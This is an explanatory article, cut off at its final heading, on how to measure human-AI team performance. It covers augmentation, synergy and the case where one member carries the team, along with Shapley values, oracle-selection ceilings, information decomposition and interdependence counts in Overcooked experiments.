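# Telling human-AI collaboration apart from an AI that carries the team

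## Why a team's score does not show who produced it

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that work on the same task. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with a classifier's suggestions on the screen and a person who plays a video game with an AI teammate. Researchers mostly judge the team by its result, such as the share of correct answers, points scored or games won. A good result then supports the common claim that AI augments people, meaning that people do better with it than without it. But the result can be the same whether the human and the AI worked together or one of them did nearly everything.

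*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment in which 225 online workers each labeled 30 items. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, some identified birds in photographs, and some classified satellite images. For each task, one group worked unaided, a second saw an AI's answer, and a third saw the AI's answer plus, on ten of the items, a short warning about how often the AI got that kind of item right. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance, without using a real model, so that 22 of the 30 answers each participant saw (73%) were right, but they told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

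*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools the results of 106 experiments, highlights two of these tasks. On the hotel-review task, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On the bird task, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI alone would have scored 73% on either. Working with the AI therefore improved people's scores on both tasks, but the combination beat the AI only on the bird task.

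### Three subtractions

Write H for the score of the human alone, A for the AI alone and T for the team. H and A are the solo baselines. Three differences then matter:

- **Augmentation** is T − H, the gain over the human alone.
- **Synergy** is T − max(H, A), the gain over whichever member is better alone.
- **The effect of removing the human** is T − A, what the team would lose if the AI did the task by itself. A negative value means the result would improve.

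| Task | H | A | T | T − H | T − max(H, A) | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 | +17 |

Augmentation is also the amount the team's score would drop without the AI, so synergy equals the smaller of two drops, the one from removing the AI and the one from removing the human. Synergy is positive exactly when the score would drop whichever member was removed.

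For the hotel reviews, "AI augments people" is true, because the team scored 14 points higher than the human alone. But the human also lowered the result, since the AI alone would have classified about four more reviews in every hundred correctly than the team did. Both happen whenever T falls between H and A, with H the lowest. This is the usual pattern in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, where the average pair beat the human alone but not the better of the human and the AI working separately.

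Augmentation even ranks the review pair (14 points) above the bird pair (9 points), which is the wrong order, because a weak human leaves the AI more room to raise the score. Readers cannot detect this error from H and T alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the relatively few studies measuring performance with generative AI tend to report only those two scores.

### A gain without any teamwork

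How could 14 points arise if nobody collaborated? Suppose a participant copies the AI's answer on a random fraction q of the reviews and relies on their own judgement for the rest. The expected score is

T = (1 − q)H + qA.

With H at 55 and A at 73, copying on 78% of the reviews gives 69%, the pair's actual score. This imaginary participant copies without judging whether the AI is right about a particular review. The gain is **substitution**, because the human's answer improves only when the AI's answer replaces it. But random copying cannot raise a score above the better of H and A, so no value of q gives the 90% scored on the birds, where H is 81 and A is 73. There, people must have been more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

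The breakdown by item fits this reading fairly well. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from two difficult kinds. In the review task, Cabrera and colleagues found gains only on the ordinary items, where following the AI was nearly always correct, and no significant difference between the groups on the difficult ones. In the bird task, participants also improved on the ordinary items, but the warning helped them correct for the AI's errors too. On two similar woodpeckers, participants who saw only the AI's answer did worse than those with no AI, while those who also saw the warning avoided that loss.

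Judging by the differences that Cabrera and colleagues report, the 69% and the 90% both come from the groups that received the warnings. The AI's answer without warnings produced no significant overall gain on either task. The evidence for the bird result is weak, with about 25 people in each group and a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

The AI-alone score of 73% also leaves out the information in the warnings. A review has only two possible labels, so a mechanical rule that reversed the AI's answer wherever a warning appeared would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without anyone reading a review. The pair's 69% looks considerably worse against that 87% than against the AI's 73%. On the birds, the same rule would also have reached 87% if the AI's mistakes on the difficult items always named the similar species. Some of the 17 points that the human seems to add on the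 birds may therefore be due to the researchers who wrote the warnings.

The reason people used the AI well on birds and badly on reviews is less certain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also poor judges of when to trust it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone makes the converse point that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing whether to trust themselves or the AI. The experiment did not test this hypothesis separately. Cabrera and colleagues suggest, more narrowly, that participants warned about a fake-review judgement still did not know whether to override it. Unaided accuracy was only 55% on a two-way choice, barely better than chance, so participants had little basis for substituting their own judgement.

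### Carrying

Players of team games say that one player carries the others when the team wins mainly because of that player. "Carry" is also the name of a role in multiplayer online battle arenas such as *League of Legends* and *Dota 2*, where two teams of usually five players try to destroy each other's base. The carry is the character who grows strong enough to do most of the damage late in the match. This role is a poor example of the looser sense, because a carry often needs teammates for protection and could not win without them.

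This section uses a strict version of the looser sense of **carrying**, in which one member produces the team's result and removing the other would lower the score little or not at all. The AI carries when T − A is near zero or negative, as on the hotel reviews. The human carries when T − H is near zero or negative, as in the satellite task, where unaided people scored about 90% and adding an AI that scored 73% made no significant difference overall. Someone who knew only that the satellite pair scored around 90% might have credited the AI with some of that result.

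An AI can also make a person's work worse. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI drafted summaries of posts and people edited them. On a seven-point quality scale, the human alone scored 5.8, the AI alone 4.7 and the pair 5.5. Removing the human would have lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing the AI would have raised it by 0.3.

### Coordination, and whether the task needs it

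The summary editors were responding to what the AI had written, yet the result was still worse than what people produced alone, so a team can work together without benefiting from it. **Coordination** means that members adjust what they do to each other, through actions, messages or division of work. It describes behaviour, whereas augmentation, synergy and carrying are defined by comparing scores. In a more successful example, also from Vaccaro and colleagues, physical therapists review an AI's analysis of a patient and send back corrections, which the AI uses to produce a new assessment. The therapists alone reached 75% accuracy, the AI without their input 87% and the combination 93%.

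A high team score does not establish that the players coordinated. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players fill a pot with onions and serve the soup. One player can pass onions across a counter to the other, or one can do the whole job while the other stands idle, and both approaches can earn similar scores. The researchers worry in particular about a human who makes up for an unresponsive software partner. The human then carries the team, and the good score hides the partner's failure.

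This can happen because cooperation in that kitchen is optional. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, formally define a solvable task as having **required cooperation** if no single agent in the group could solve it alone. Their example is a parcel that needs a plane to carry it to another city and a truck to take it from the airport to its final address. If the parcel only has to cross town, the truck can deliver it alone, so cooperation is **optional** even when a plane is available.

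In a required-cooperation task with an all-or-nothing score, the solo scores H and A are both zero, so subtraction can't show each member's share. T − H and T − A both equal T, so each member gets credit for the whole result and the credits add up to 2T. Shapley values, a method from game theory, are one way to divide the total without counting it twice. The zeros do show that neither member carried the other, since neither could score without the other.

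Whether a task requires cooperation also depends on who is available. Zhang and Kambhampati show that many such tasks become solvable by one "super agent" that combines the abilities of the others, such as a truck that can fly. Similarly, if an AI gains the ability it needed its partner for, cooperation becomes optional, and the AI may begin to carry the pair without any change in the team's score.

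### When AI alone is the wrong comparison

So far we have used T − A to test whether the human adds anything, but it sometimes fails as a guide to whether the human should be there.

The clearest case is a task that the AI cannot do alone. An AI may read a scan well, but somebody has to position the patient, so the whole procedure has no AI-alone score to subtract. Vaccaro and colleagues required every study to report H, A and T, which excluded tasks that one or both members could not perform alone. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a typology, includes a cluster of six studies, 11% of its sample, in which one human and one AI depend on each other to finish the task. A finding that human-AI pairs lack synergy does not apply to these teams.

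Safety raises a different problem, more with the score than with the comparison, because plain accuracy counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point to radiology and bail decisions, where a rare mistake can be extremely harmful and a person may be worth including to catch a few of those mistakes, even if the AI is more accurate on average. In an invented example of 1,000 scans, the AI alone makes 20 errors, 5 of them missed tumours, and the human-AI pair makes 30 errors, 1 of them a missed tumour. Adding the human lowers accuracy by one percentage point. But if a missed tumour counts as c ordinary errors, the AI's weighted error total is 15 + 5c and the pair's is 29 + c, so the pair is better whenever c exceeds 3.5, and most people would put c far higher.

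For some tasks, the law requires a person whatever the score. *California SB 1120* (2024), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed health professional may make that determination. The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific about who decides. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to the Council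 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement.

An insurer in California cannot respond to a negative T − A by letting the software refuse claims. It must choose between a physician with the AI and a physician without it, so the right measure is augmentation or a comparison of two ways of setting up the pair. The AI-alone score still has one use, because a reviewer who approves every output gives the team exactly the AI's score. If T equals A, that is a reason to look at what the reviewer does, though it does not prove rubber-stamping, since corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the European rule, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a trained person has the power to stop the system, but it takes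 an experiment to find out whether that person notices the AI's mistakes.

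## Formal ways to divide a team's result between its members

The simplest measure of a member's share is its **removal effect**, which is T − H for the AI and T − A for the human. On the hotel reviews (H = 55, A = 73, T = 69), the AI's removal effect is 14 and the human's is −4. These values help an organisation decide whether to keep each member, but they do not divide the team's result, because they add up to 10 rather than 69.

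### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does divide the result. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time, each receiving credit for the change in score when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. In a team of n members, member i receives

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

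where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group and v(S) is its score. A human and an AI can join in only two orders. If E is the score of a team with nobody in it, the formula reduces to

- human: ½ [(H − E) + (T − A)]
- AI: ½ [(A − E) + (T − H)]

The human's share depends heavily on E. E could be 0, because no review gets a correct label if nobody labels them. The human then adds 55 points by joining first and −4 by joining second, an average of 25.5. E could also be 50, because tossing a coin for each review would label about half of them correctly. The human then adds only 5 points by joining first and still −4 by joining second, an average of 0.5.

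| Method | Human | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | −4 | 14 | 10 |
| Shapley value, E = 0 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 69 |
| Shapley value, E = 50 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 19 |

Raising E by 50 lowers each member's share by 25 points, which cuts the human's from 25.5 to 0.5. For a choice between two labels, 50 seems the more sensible value for E, since a coin flip would score that without any skill. Other tasks, such as writing a summary, have no obvious score for guessing.

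The human's removal effect, −4, is what the human adds once the AI is there. The Shapley value is 0.5 because it averages that −4 with the 5 points by which the human alone beats guessing. An organisation that already has the AI will never face the case where the human works alone, so −4 is more useful for deciding whether to add a person.

Neither method takes into account what each member did. When a task needs both members and H, A and E are all zero, the Shapley value splits the score equally, even if one member did almost all the work.

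### The interaction term

The **interaction term** shows how far one member's contribution depends on the other's presence:

I = T − H − A + E.

This equals (T − A) − (H − E), which is what the human adds to the AI minus what the human adds to an empty team. A member's Shapley value is the removal effect minus half of I, so the two methods disagree in the table and would agree if I were zero. On the reviews, with E at 50, I is −9.

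The sign of the interaction is not a reliable test of teamwork. On the bird images, the pair beat both members, yet with E at 0 the interaction is 90 − 81 − 73 = −64. Guessing would have to score more than 64% to make it positive.

The number is so low because the human and the AI can each identify many of the same birds. A pair that gives the correct answer whenever either member has it scores H + A − B, where B is the share of items that both get right. With E at 0, its interaction is −B, so even perfect use of both members' answers gives a negative value. The interaction is positive when members achieve little apart, as with the parcel that needs both a plane and a truck, where I equals the whole score.

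### Oracle selection and correlated errors

Researchers call that perfect choice between two answers **oracle selection**. It fails only on items that both members get wrong. If their errors are independent, its score is

O = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − A).

This gives about 88% for the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and about 95% for the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). The review pair scored 19 points below its ceiling, and the bird pair scored 5 points below.

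Errors are rarely independent, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose a human and an AI each get 90% of easy items right and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each scores 70%, so if their errors were independent across all items, both would fail on 9% of them. But even if their errors are independent within each difficulty level, both fail on 1% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. The team's ceiling, the share of items that at least one of them gets right, is therefore 87% instead of 91%.

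Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the excess of shared errors as C, the share of items both get wrong minus (1 − H)(1 − A). The ceiling then becomes

O = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − A) − C.

On the reviews, the ceiling would be 73%, the AI's own score, if people also missed every item the AI missed, and 100% if people and the AI never missed the same item. The average scores, 55% for people and 73% for the AI, are compatible with either case.

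Shi and colleagues measured how much human and AI errors overlapped on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, which put the team's ceiling at 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13%, and the ceiling would have been 87%. The most a team can gain over its better member is the smaller of two shares: questions only the human got right (12.7% here) and questions only the AI got right (15.5%).

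A second AI would have been a less useful partner than the people. On held-out test questions, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and an AI, but at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The ceiling was 78.1–79.1% for the human-AI pairs and 74.9% for the two models.

A formula from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, shows what a correlation of ρ would do to the earlier examples. The share of items both get wrong is

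(1 − H)(1 − A) + ρ √[H(1 − H) A(1 − A)].

With ρ at 0.41, the ceiling falls from 88% to 79% for the reviews and from 95% to 88% for the birds. The bird pair scored 90%, above this ceiling, so either errors on the bird task were less correlated than in Shi and colleagues' data, or the warnings helped people identify birds that neither they nor the AI would have got right alone.

The correlation can also rise when people see the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues showed some people three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy, 61.7%, was about the same as that of unaided people, but on the questions Sonnet had got wrong they scored 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided people. That would lower the ceiling to about 72%. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to conditions at random, so the comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop.

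Two other papers reach similar conclusions about overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that as the human's and AI's information overlaps more, the range of AI ability in which the pair can do better than either could alone gets narrower. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on forecasting questions, prompting models to make different errors from people had limited effect.

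To get near its best possible score, a pair must also know which member is right, and pairs often don't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined human and AI answers with a rule that chose between them based on their confidence. The AI alone scored 68.9% and the rule scored 69.3%. Oracle selection, which picks the correct answer whenever either member has it, would have scored 77.8%, so the rule gained 0.4 of a possible 8.9 points.

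In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people saw an AI's advice and made the final choice themselves. They calculated the ceiling on the pairs' accuracy item by item, counting an item as solved if the AI was right and otherwise using the share of unaided people who got it right. This method requires only that the AI's answers are fixed, so errors need not be independent across items. The pairs achieved 38% of the available gain over the better member on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on logic questions.

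### Complementarity potential

Oracle selection limits only a pair that chooses between two existing answers. A radiologist who suspects cancer and an AI that finds none could compare their reasons and diagnose a benign tumour, which neither had proposed. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, use a similar example to separate two kinds of possible improvement.

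They define **complementarity potential** as the whole loss (for instance, the number of errors) of the better member working alone. If lᴴ and lᴬ are the human's and the AI's losses on one item, and the AI is better overall, the potential is the sum of

- an *inherent* part, the average of max(0, lᴬ − lᴴ), which the human's own answers could remove, and
- a *collaborative* part, the average of min(lᴴ, lᴬ), which would require an answer better than either member's.

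In a worked example from Hemmer and colleagues, the AI gets 13 of 25 decisions wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The AI is the better of the two, so the potential for improvement is its 13 errors. Of these, 8 are inherent potential, because the human gets them right, and 5 are collaborative potential, because both get them wrong. Working together, the pair makes 9 errors, so it has realised 4 of the 13. Hemmer and colleagues call this realised part the complementarity effect. When the loss is an error rate, it is the same as synergy, T − max(H, A), which is the team's accuracy minus that of its better member working alone.

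On the hotel reviews, the potential is 27 points and the effect is −4 points. If the errors were independent, 14.85 points of that potential would be inherent and 12.15 collaborative. On the birds, the potential is 19 points, of which 13.9 are inherent and 5.1 collaborative, and the effect is 9 points.

The collaborative part is harder to achieve on the reviews than its size suggests. There are only two labels, so when the human and the AI are both wrong, they have given the same answer and would have to reject it despite agreeing. When both misidentify a bird, they may give different names, and that disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

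In the 25-item example, the pair gained 3 items by using the human's correct answers. It also solved 3 of the 5 items that both members had got wrong, but it got 2 wrong that the AI alone would have got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract those 2 from the 3 newly solved items, which leaves a collaborative effect of 1. A pair with a collaborative effect of zero may therefore have solved several items that neither member could solve alone and missed as many that one member would have got right, some of them because it trusted the wrong member.

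### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition measures how much the members' answers reveal about a target, whereas the methods above compare scores. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced it. The information is measured in bits, by how much knowing the answers reduces uncertainty about the target. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely.

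Take a lamp whose switch someone may have wired upside down. The human reports whether the switch is up or down, and the AI reports whether the wiring is normal or reversed. If all four combinations are equally likely, either answer alone leaves the chance that the lamp is on at one half, but the two together settle it. This information is *synergistic*. If both members could see the lamp and reported the same thing, the information would be *redundant*, and if only the AI could see it, the information would be *unique* to the AI. The total is

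I(H, A; Y) = unique to H + unique to A + redundant + synergistic,

where H and A now stand for the two answers and Y for the target.

The data give three quantities: the information in the human's answer, in the AI's answer, and in both together. There are four unknowns, so researchers must choose a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the proposed definitions rest on requirements that sometimes conflict, so none is best for every purpose. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two members' individual amounts of information. This is the largest redundancy that any valid definition allows, so by the equation it also gives the largest synergistic part.

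A rough calculation from the hotel-review averages assumes that half the reviews are fake, that the human and the AI are each as accurate on fake reviews as on genuine ones, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the AI's answer provides 0.159 bits of information about whether a review is fake, the human's answer provides 0.007, and the two together provide 0.164. If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two individual amounts, the human contributes no unique information, and about 0.006 bits are synergistic.

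Those 0.006 bits would not improve any answer. The AI is right 77% of the time when the two agree and 69% of the time when they disagree, so following the AI is the best choice in both cases and the score remains 73%. Synergistic information can therefore be positive even when the pair does no better than its better member. To get closer to the 88% ceiling, the pair would need information beyond the two labels, such as when the AI tends to fail.

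Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to 3,038 answers from 343 people who answered a question alone and then again with a chatbot. The target was whether the final answer was correct. They found a positive synergistic part but point out that people who indiscriminately switched to the AI's answer would also produce one.

Riedl and Weidmann therefore looked at the 1,395 cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Someone who copies the AI at random with probability q keeps their own correct answer with probability 1 − q and adopts a correct AI answer with probability q, so the two rates add up to 1. The observed rates added up to 1.47. This is better evidence of judgement than the decomposition, though they inferred whether the AI was right from separate runs, not from the conversations.

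### Rotating people through random teams

Averages can also hide which people gain. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) points out that human-AI pairs may outperform both people alone and the AI alone on average, even if no pair does better than its stronger member would alone. This can happen when people who are better than the AI ignore it and people who are worse copy it.

The bird scores, for example, could have arisen without anyone judging the AI's answers. Suppose 63% of participants recognised every bird and ignored the AI, while the other 37% scored 49% alone and always copied its answers. The averages would be 81% alone and 90% with the AI, as observed. The random-copying formula rules out this explanation only if everyone copies at the same rate. Such an extreme mix is unlikely, but a milder one could account for some of the 9-point gain.

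To credit a particular person, researchers need to see that person in several teams. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, developed a way to do this with groups of people. They first measured everyone's skill alone, then repeatedly assigned people to teams at random and predicted each team's score from its members' solo skills. A person's contribution beyond solo skill is

c(i) = the average, over that person's teams, of (actual score − predicted score).

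Random assignment matters because good teammates might otherwise choose each other. As the number of teams grows, the effects of particular teammates average out, and what remains is the person's own contribution. Riedl and Weidmann cite this study as evidence that the ability to work out what others know and intend predicts how well people perform in teams but not how well they perform alone.

The same approach could work with AI. Suppose people who score 55% on reviews when working alone usually reach 69% with an AI, and one of them regularly reaches 74%. That person may contribute 5 points more than their solo skill predicts, or may just suit this AI. Riedl and Rosas note that an experiment with only one AI partner cannot isolate the effect of a particular pairing, so the person would have to work with several AIs. Cabrera and colleagues' participants each worked with one AI or none, so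 their data cannot show anyone's individual contribution.

Rotation also helps with tasks that nobody can do alone, which have no solo scores H and A. For these, Riedl and Rosas recommend assigning members to teams at random, ideally more than once, and using ratings of each member's skill from other tasks in place of solo scores.

### What counts as removing a member

There are several ways to remove someone from a team. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four of them in teams of four to six language-model agents that worked on tasks such as programming and office work. They deleted an agent, asked another language model to estimate what would happen without it, replaced its underlying model, or improved its prompt.

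Measuring credit by deleting an agent gave much of the credit to the coordinator in teams that had one, because those teams struggled to function without it. Replacing the agent's model while keeping its role spread the credit more evenly. On a planning task with a central coordinator, the evenness score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, where 1 means equal shares. An agent can be indispensable because of its position even when another model would do the job just as well.

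Estimating the effect of removing a member took fewer resources than running the smaller team, but it was unreliable. On the planning task, the estimates differed from the results of real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the team failed. Using a more capable model as the judge did not consistently improve the estimates.

The results also depended on what the other agents could do. Averaged over tasks, the removal effect and the Shapley value ranked agents fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.82. But on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role, the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. The two measures disagree more when agents can replace each other. For example, if two identical AIs score 73% whether they work alone or together, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so each has a removal effect of zero, while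 the Shapley value with E at 0 gives each 36.5 points.

Changing the measure of success could reverse the ranking. In a simulated medical team, giving the specialist agent a different model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on medical ethics.

A claim about what the human contributed is incomplete unless it says what replaces the human in the comparison. For the hotel reviews, there are at least three possible replacements. If the AI works alone, the human's contribution is −4. If the replacement is a mechanical rule that reverses the AI's answer wherever a warning appears, which scores 87%, the contribution is −18. If the replacement is another typical participant, the contribution is zero on average.

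### How strong the AI-alone baseline should be

The AI's solo score also depends on how many attempts the researchers give it. If an AI is right 73% of the time on a two-way choice and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, a majority vote of three attempts is right 82% of the time, and a vote of five 87%. The synergy on the birds would shrink from 9 points to 3 if the five-attempt vote were the baseline. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The AI's answers in Cabrera and colleagues' study were fixed, so voting would not have improved them at all.

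Running a model many times does not by itself make the baseline stronger. Xu and colleagues used a vote, taking the most common of 20 answers. In one analysis, Riedl and Weidmann ran each model 50 times on every question to estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. Those repeated runs make the baseline more precise but do not raise it.

Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right sets the baseline too high, unless an automatic check such as a proof checker can pick out the right answer. Three independent attempts, each with a 73% chance of being right, would include a correct one 98% of the time, but without such a check somebody would still have to recognise it.

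Better prompts can matter as much as extra attempts. When Lu and colleagues optimised the prompts of one to three agents on the office tasks, success rose by 10.5 to 15 percentage points, more than the entire synergy on the birds. They tuned the prompts on 100 examples separate from the evaluation examples. Without that separation, the best prompt may be the one that happens to suit the test questions. A person who writes a prompt also contributes work, though only once rather than for every item.

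The human baseline needs the same care, because combining several people's answers can raise accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' data, individuals scored 43.5% and the majority answer of several people scored 49.9%. Shi and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, leftover early data had given their unaided condition about seven answers per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. The larger group voted more accurately, which made assistance look harmful when it was not, so the researchers removed the extra answers.

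A mismatch in tools can also distort the result. On two of Shi and colleagues' question sets, the AI tested alone could search the web, but the AI that assisted people could not. The pairs were therefore compared with a stronger system than the one helping them.

How strong the baseline should be depends on the claim. To show that a person adds something to a particular AI, researchers should give the AI alone the same model, tools, prompt and number of attempts as it has in the pair. To show that the task needs a person at all, they should compare the pair with the best automatic system available at a similar cost, including one that votes over several attempts or uses a carefully tuned prompt. Beating a single attempt with a default prompt supports only the first claim, and perhaps not even that if the person could ask the AI several times.

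## Cooking-game experiments that count how often partners depend on each other

Subtracting scores shows how much a member contributed to the team, but not what the members did together. Researchers can study that directly by logging every move in a game and counting cases of **interdependence**, where one player's action enables an action by the other. The cooking game *Overcooked* suits this approach because it has few kinds of action and a program can record all of them.

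In the research version of the game, two cooks move around a small grid. To serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to a serving station. A cook can hold only one object at a time, and a counter has room for only one. Both cooks get the same points for every soup. One cook can often do the whole job, because in many kitchens each cook can reach everything.

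Biswas and colleagues compared two kitchens. In *Counter Circuit*, a corridor loops around a long central counter. A cook can carry each onion around the loop to the pots or leave it on the counter for the other cook to pick up from the far side, so cooperation is optional. In *Forced Coordination*, a counter splits the kitchen, with onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving station on the other, so neither cook can make soup alone.

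### From moves to a count

The measure starts by translating each move into the notation of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. An action a has three lists of facts: pre(a), which must be true before the action; add(a), which the action makes true; and del(a), which it makes false. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which

add(earlier action) ⊆ pre(later action).

In words, the later action needs what the earlier action made true. The player who acts first is the *giver* and the other is the *receiver*. An onion that crosses the counter in Counter Circuit goes through these steps:

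| Step | Action | Must be true before | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giver puts an onion on the counter | Giver holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
| 2 | Receiver picks it up | Onion is on the counter | Receiver holds the onion |
| 3 | Receiver puts it in the pot | Receiver holds the onion | Onion is in the pot |
| 4 | Receiver serves the finished soup | Receiver holds the filled dish | Soup is served |

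Steps 1 and 2 form an interdependence. Step 3 also depends on the result of step 2, but the same player takes both steps, so that pair does not count.

The interdependence is **constructive** if it passes two tests. First, it must reach the goal, which means the onion ends up in a soup the team serves. Second, it must not loop, which means the giver must not get the onion back in the same state and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The onion in the table passes both tests. It would fail the first if time ran out with the soup still in the pot, and the second if the receiver put the onion back on the counter and the giver picked it up again.

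The looping test can exclude help that was useful. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a nurse in a rescue game who frees their hands by giving a medical kit to a police officer, then takes it back and treats a victim with it. They solve this by labelling the kit as in a different state while the officer holds it. The count therefore depends partly on how much detail the researchers use to describe the objects.

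### Four agents with four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested agents from four training methods: FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. Each method first creates a varied population of artificial players, then trains a new agent to earn points with partners drawn from it. The aim is an agent that can play with someone it has never met, an ability researchers call *zero-shot coordination*.

Each agent played with a scripted partner, a copy of itself, a model that imitates human players, and real people. The people were university students, who each played 16 one-minute rounds. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, ran a pilot with 5 and describe the final sample as 31, but they also write that 36 people played with the agents.

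The scripted partner followed half of a known strategy for Counter Circuit, placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE averaged 36 points and 0.60 constructive interdependencies per game, compared with 4.43 when both players followed the strategy. MEP averaged 43 points and 0.83 interdependencies, compared with 6.59. The 0.83 comes from the results table, but the accompanying text has 1.83. HSP and FCP scored nothing.

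If a soup earns 20 points, as in the standard game, COLE's 36 points equal 1.8 soups, which need more than five onions. Since there was less than one useful handover per game, COLE must have fetched most of those onions itself, and so carried the team.

Games in which an agent plays with a copy of itself show most clearly that equal scores can come from different play. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points with their copies, but COLE averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP only 1.82. With the simulated human, MEP earned 140 points and averaged 1.05 constructive interdependencies. The 1.05 may be wrong, because the tables list the same values for MEP with its copy as with the simulated human, 1.05 in one kitchen and 29.5 in the other.

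### Results with people

The averages with human partners were as follows. "Unanswered" is the share of human-started attempts that the agent did not take up.

| Kitchen | Agent | Points | Constructive interdependencies | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit (optional) | COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| | MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| | HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| | FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |
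| Forced Coordination (required) | COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| | MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| | HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| | FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score indicates cooperation reasonably well when the task requires it, but poorly when cooperation is optional.

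The Forced Coordination layout almost guarantees a strong correlation between score and interdependencies, however well the two cooks work together, so the 0.81 is less informative than it looks. Every soup requires passing three onions and a dish across the counter. That makes four interdependencies per 20-point soup, or one for every 5 points. At that rate, COLE's 56.9 points should come with 11.4 interdependencies, and the table lists 11.37. The counts for the other three agents are within 0.15 of the values calculated this way.

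The low correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative. COLE's 76.2 points there correspond to nearly four soups, which take about 15 onions and dishes. The players usefully passed about two of these. They also passed other objects to no purpose, and COLE's teams averaged 6.29 interdependencies that failed one of the tests, more than three times as many as passed. The best-scoring team for each agent had more constructive interdependencies than that agent's average team, but a team that serves more soups also has more chances to pass things.

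The share of unanswered attempts probably overstates how often an agent ignored an invitation. The measure counts any object placed on a counter as an attempt to cooperate, because the partner could pick it up. But players can hold only one thing, so they may put an onion down just to free their hands, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some people preferred to work alone. Even in Forced Coordination, where players have to hand objects over, the agents left 37% to 41% of attempts unanswered. The rates in Counter Circuit are 32 to 62 percentage points higher, a large difference even if many of the onions were not meant as invitations.

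### Unfamiliar kitchens

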